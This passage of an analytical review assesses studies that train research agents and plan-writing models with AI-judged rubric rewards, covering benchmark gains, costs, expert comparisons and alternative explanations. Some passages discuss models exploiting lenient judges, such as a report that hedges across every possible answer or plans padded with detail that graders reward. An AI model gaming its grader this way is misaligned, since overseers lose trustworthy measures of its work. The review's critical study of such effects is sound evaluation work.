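All 16 scores rose, by 2.3 to 16.0 points. Random variation in the grading is unlikely to explain this, because when Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same answers twice, the averages on HealthBench and ResearchQA changed by no more than 0.25 points. Repeating the training could change the scores more than repeating the grading did.

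The gains on DeepResearch Bench are larger than they look because the score splits 100 points between the report and a reference. DR Tulu's reports went from about 64% of the reference's points (39/61) to about 83%.

The agents improved most in the areas their rewards emphasised. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu gained 9.2 points in depth and 7.9 in comprehensiveness, but only 2.9 in readability. On ScholarQA-CS2, the two citation measures accounted for about 70% of the gain for both DR Tulu and the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent. The *DEEPRUBRIC* agent's reports also covered more of the necessary points, but the share of their paragraphs that addressed the question didn't rise (94.2 before, 94.0 after).

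Judged training improved *Dr.Credit*'s 8-billion-parameter agent on both ResearchQA and ResearchRubrics, but how it compared with much larger models depended heavily on who wrote the grading criteria. *Dr.Credit* gave the same search tools to five leading models, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored higher than all five on ResearchQA, where GPT-4.1-mini wrote the criteria, but lower than all five on ResearchRubrics, where people wrote them.

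### Length and cost

Shao and colleagues measured the length and cost of answers on ScholarQA-CS2, with lengths given relative to DR Tulu's. Coverage is the share of necessary points that an answer includes.

| System | Relative length | Coverage | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer-8B | 0.66 | 78.6 | $0.019 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 0.69 | 83.1 | $0.13 |
| DR Tulu | 1.00 | 92.4 | $0.0019 |
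| Ai2 ScholarQA | 1.11 | 88.1 | $1.30 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.13 | 89.5 | $0.032 |
| GPT-5 with search | 1.25 | 92.3 | $0.29 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 3.41 | 91.5 | $1.80 |

DR Tulu is cheap partly because it is small and partly because it mainly uses a free paper search for these questions. The figures exclude training costs. *DEEPRUBRIC* estimates that DR Tulu's first 1,900 training steps cost at least $30,000. A user switching from OpenAI's agent would save $30,000 after about 17,000 questions.

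The *DEEPRUBRIC* agent cost about $1,700 to train. It averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu at step 1,900. But DR Tulu kept improving and reached 69.8 by step 4,000. Further training of the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent on the same 9,000 questions did not help and could lower its scores. It reached 69.4 with 18,000 questions and twice as many steps.

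### Questions about gene variants

DR Tulu's test on gene variants uses facts from human experts rather than a model. Shao and colleagues took the answers from a published assessment of 24 variants, in which two members of a group of medical professionals and geneticists agreed on each answer. The researchers wrote the test's 47 questions themselves from this material. A typical question asks whether a variant stops a protein from working, gives it a harmful new effect or makes it interfere with the protein from the healthy copy of the gene.

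GPT-4.1 graded each report on four measures:

- **Final answer:** the share of the experts' one to three key facts that the report mentions.
- **Evidence support:** the share of cited statements that agree with their sources.
- **Evidence quality:** whether the cited statements include the kind of evidence requested.
- **Evidence synthesis:** whether at least one statement relates several sources to one another.

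DR Tulu did much better than untrained Qwen3-8B on all four measures. It was competitive with the larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the three evidence measures, but it gave fewer correct final answers than either. Answer correctness was the only measure based on the experts' facts. An agent can describe and cite its evidence well and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Shao and colleagues didn't test the SFT version, so the comparison with the untrained model can't show how much DR Tulu learned from judged training and how much from GPT-5's examples.

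The final-answer measure may also be too lenient. In one sample report, DR Tulu concludes that a variant most likely has a harmful new effect, but adds that loss of function or interference with the healthy copy may contribute, which covers all three possible answers. A judge that checks only whether the report mentions the experts' answer could give credit whichever answer is right.

The sample is also small. If a system answers 60% of 47 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. Shao and colleagues averaged ten runs for DR Tulu and three for the larger systems, which reduces variation between runs but doesn't make the questions more representative. They blocked the published assessment from the results of their own search tools to stop systems from copying it. They couldn't do this for the commercial systems, but none of those cited it.

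### Expert comparisons of research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used AI-judged rewards to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, then had people judge the results. The model doesn't search, so the study is only indirect evidence about research agents.

To create the training material, Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and wrote up to three research goals for each, with 15 criteria and a reference solution per goal. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the criteria to ten per goal and chose the best set from each paper. One goal is to develop an automatic way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, and the rest add requirements it doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

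A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans using the criteria and the reference solution, neither of which the policy could see. The grader first listed the plan's weaknesses. For each criterion, it then checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including that the plan should be specific, have no overlooked flaws and avoid unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if that part broke none of the guidelines. The reward was

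reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required tags. A plan that met six of ten criteria in 800 words therefore scored −0.4.

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan by the trained model with one by the untrained model. They had 45 minutes for each comparison.

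| Question | Favoured the trained model's plan (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0 |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4 |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5 |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7 |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4 |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that training with AI-judged rewards can produce plans that experts prefer, although they found the new ones more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the answers about results are predictions.

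Goel and colleagues also report that the trained model won 31 of the 33 goals on which all three experts agreed. This adds little to the 70% result. If every expert had an independent 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, all three would choose it on about 34 of 100 goals and reject it on about 3, so it would still win more than 90% of the unanimous goals. The results provide no evidence that the experts agreed on which goals the training had helped with.

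### Whether the gains held under stronger judges

Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade plans for machine learning, medicine and recent preprints from several sciences. The trained models scored higher in all three areas. The paper's abstract gives relative gains of 12% to 22%, but its results section gives 10% to 15%.

These judges were less independent than the experts because they used the same kind of rubrics and the same seven guidelines as the training grader, and Claude had also selected the training criteria. When the three models compared the plans using the experts' instructions, their majority vote agreed only weakly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

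A high score from Claude also didn't guarantee a good plan. A smaller trained policy met 29.7% of the criteria, while the reference solutions, which summarised what the published papers had done, met only 24.1%. Goel and colleagues attribute the reference solutions' low score to vague summaries by Llama 4 Maverick. A policy that learns to add detail could therefore outscore the published method without proposing a better one.

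Still, the stronger judge was useful for deciding when to stop training. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 Claude's scores no longer kept pace. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Claude's scores for the plans' efficiency in cost and effort also fell, while the training grader's rose. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's assessment.

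The experts' preference contrasts with the reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine. The training method may explain some of the difference, since Goel and colleagues limited plan length, applied guidelines against flaws to every criterion and stopped training early.

### Other explanations for the gains

Agents might score higher after training because they write more, have learned the expected format, imitate a stronger teacher or have practised on questions like those in the tests. The table shows which comparisons rule out each explanation.

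| Comparison | Longer text | Learned format | Imitating a teacher | Similar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent after SFT and after judged training | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| DR Tulu and untrained Qwen3-8B on gene variants | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Expert comparison of research plans | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner trained on medicine, tested on other fields | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

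DR Tulu's score can't come from length alone, since OpenAI's agent wrote over three times as much and covered slightly less. But the two systems with the shortest answers in the length table also had the lowest coverage. If DR Tulu's reports were that short after SFT, writing more could explain some of its 11-point gain in coverage. We can't tell, because Shao and colleagues give the length of reports only for the fully trained agent. In the study of research plans, the 750-word limit prevented large increases in length, although plans could still grow up to that limit.

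Learning the format matters a great deal early on. SFT on just 200 examples raised the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent's average from 40.6 to 60.8, and judged training then added 7.5 points. SFT also accounts for about two-thirds of DR Tulu's total improvement over the untrained model. Comparing an agent before and after judged training removes most of this effect, because SFT has already taught it to use the tools and write a cited report. DR Tulu's format reward also peaked early in reinforcement learning, while its benchmark scores kept rising for thousands of steps. Subtler habits, such as a style of heading that judges like, could still contribute. The untrained planner already followed the required format more than 99% of the time, so the format can't explain the experts' preference.

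**Imitating a teacher.** DR Tulu learned from GPT-5's examples during SFT, but it had that advantage both before and after judged training. It averaged 65.6 on the four benchmarks, well above GPT-5 with the same search tools (51.3) but about level with GPT-5 using its own search (65.8).

Shao and colleagues also tried a second round of SFT on the agent's own best attempts, keeping only long reports that scored above 0.6 for both rubric coverage and citation precision. This improved the SFT model slightly but made the results after reinforcement learning worse. Using a judge to select good examples didn't replace training on the judge's rewards.

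Goel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the gains don't come only from imitating a stronger model, because they used no SFT on a teacher's plans and had a copy of the model grade its plans. SFT on the reference solutions reduced the share of criteria that a smaller model met from 12.0% to 3.4%. Stronger models still influenced the training by writing and selecting the criteria.

**Similar test questions.** A map of question topics in *DEEPRUBRIC* shows the ScholarQA-CS2 questions among DR Tulu's training questions, and more of the ResearchQA questions near *DEEPRUBRIC*'s own training questions. The gains partly follow this pattern. DR Tulu gained more on ScholarQA-CS2 (16.0 points against 6.5), and the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent gained more on ResearchQA (10.4 against 7.2). HealthBench may show the same effect. DR Tulu's score rose by 14.7 points after its full training, which included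 medical questions, but barely changed after an early 500-step run that used only questions about scientific literature. That run was much shorter, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Similarity to the training data can't explain all of the gains. The *Dr.Credit* agent gained 11.3 points on held-out questions from its training collection and an average of 8.6 on the three outside benchmarks. The planner trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on goals from the preprints, according to the three stronger judges. It also did better on the preprints than the planner trained on earlier preprints. So what it learned was not specific to medicine, but it may have been a general habit of writing detailed plans that judges reward. The experts' comparison covered only the planner trained on machine-learning papers, not the medical one.
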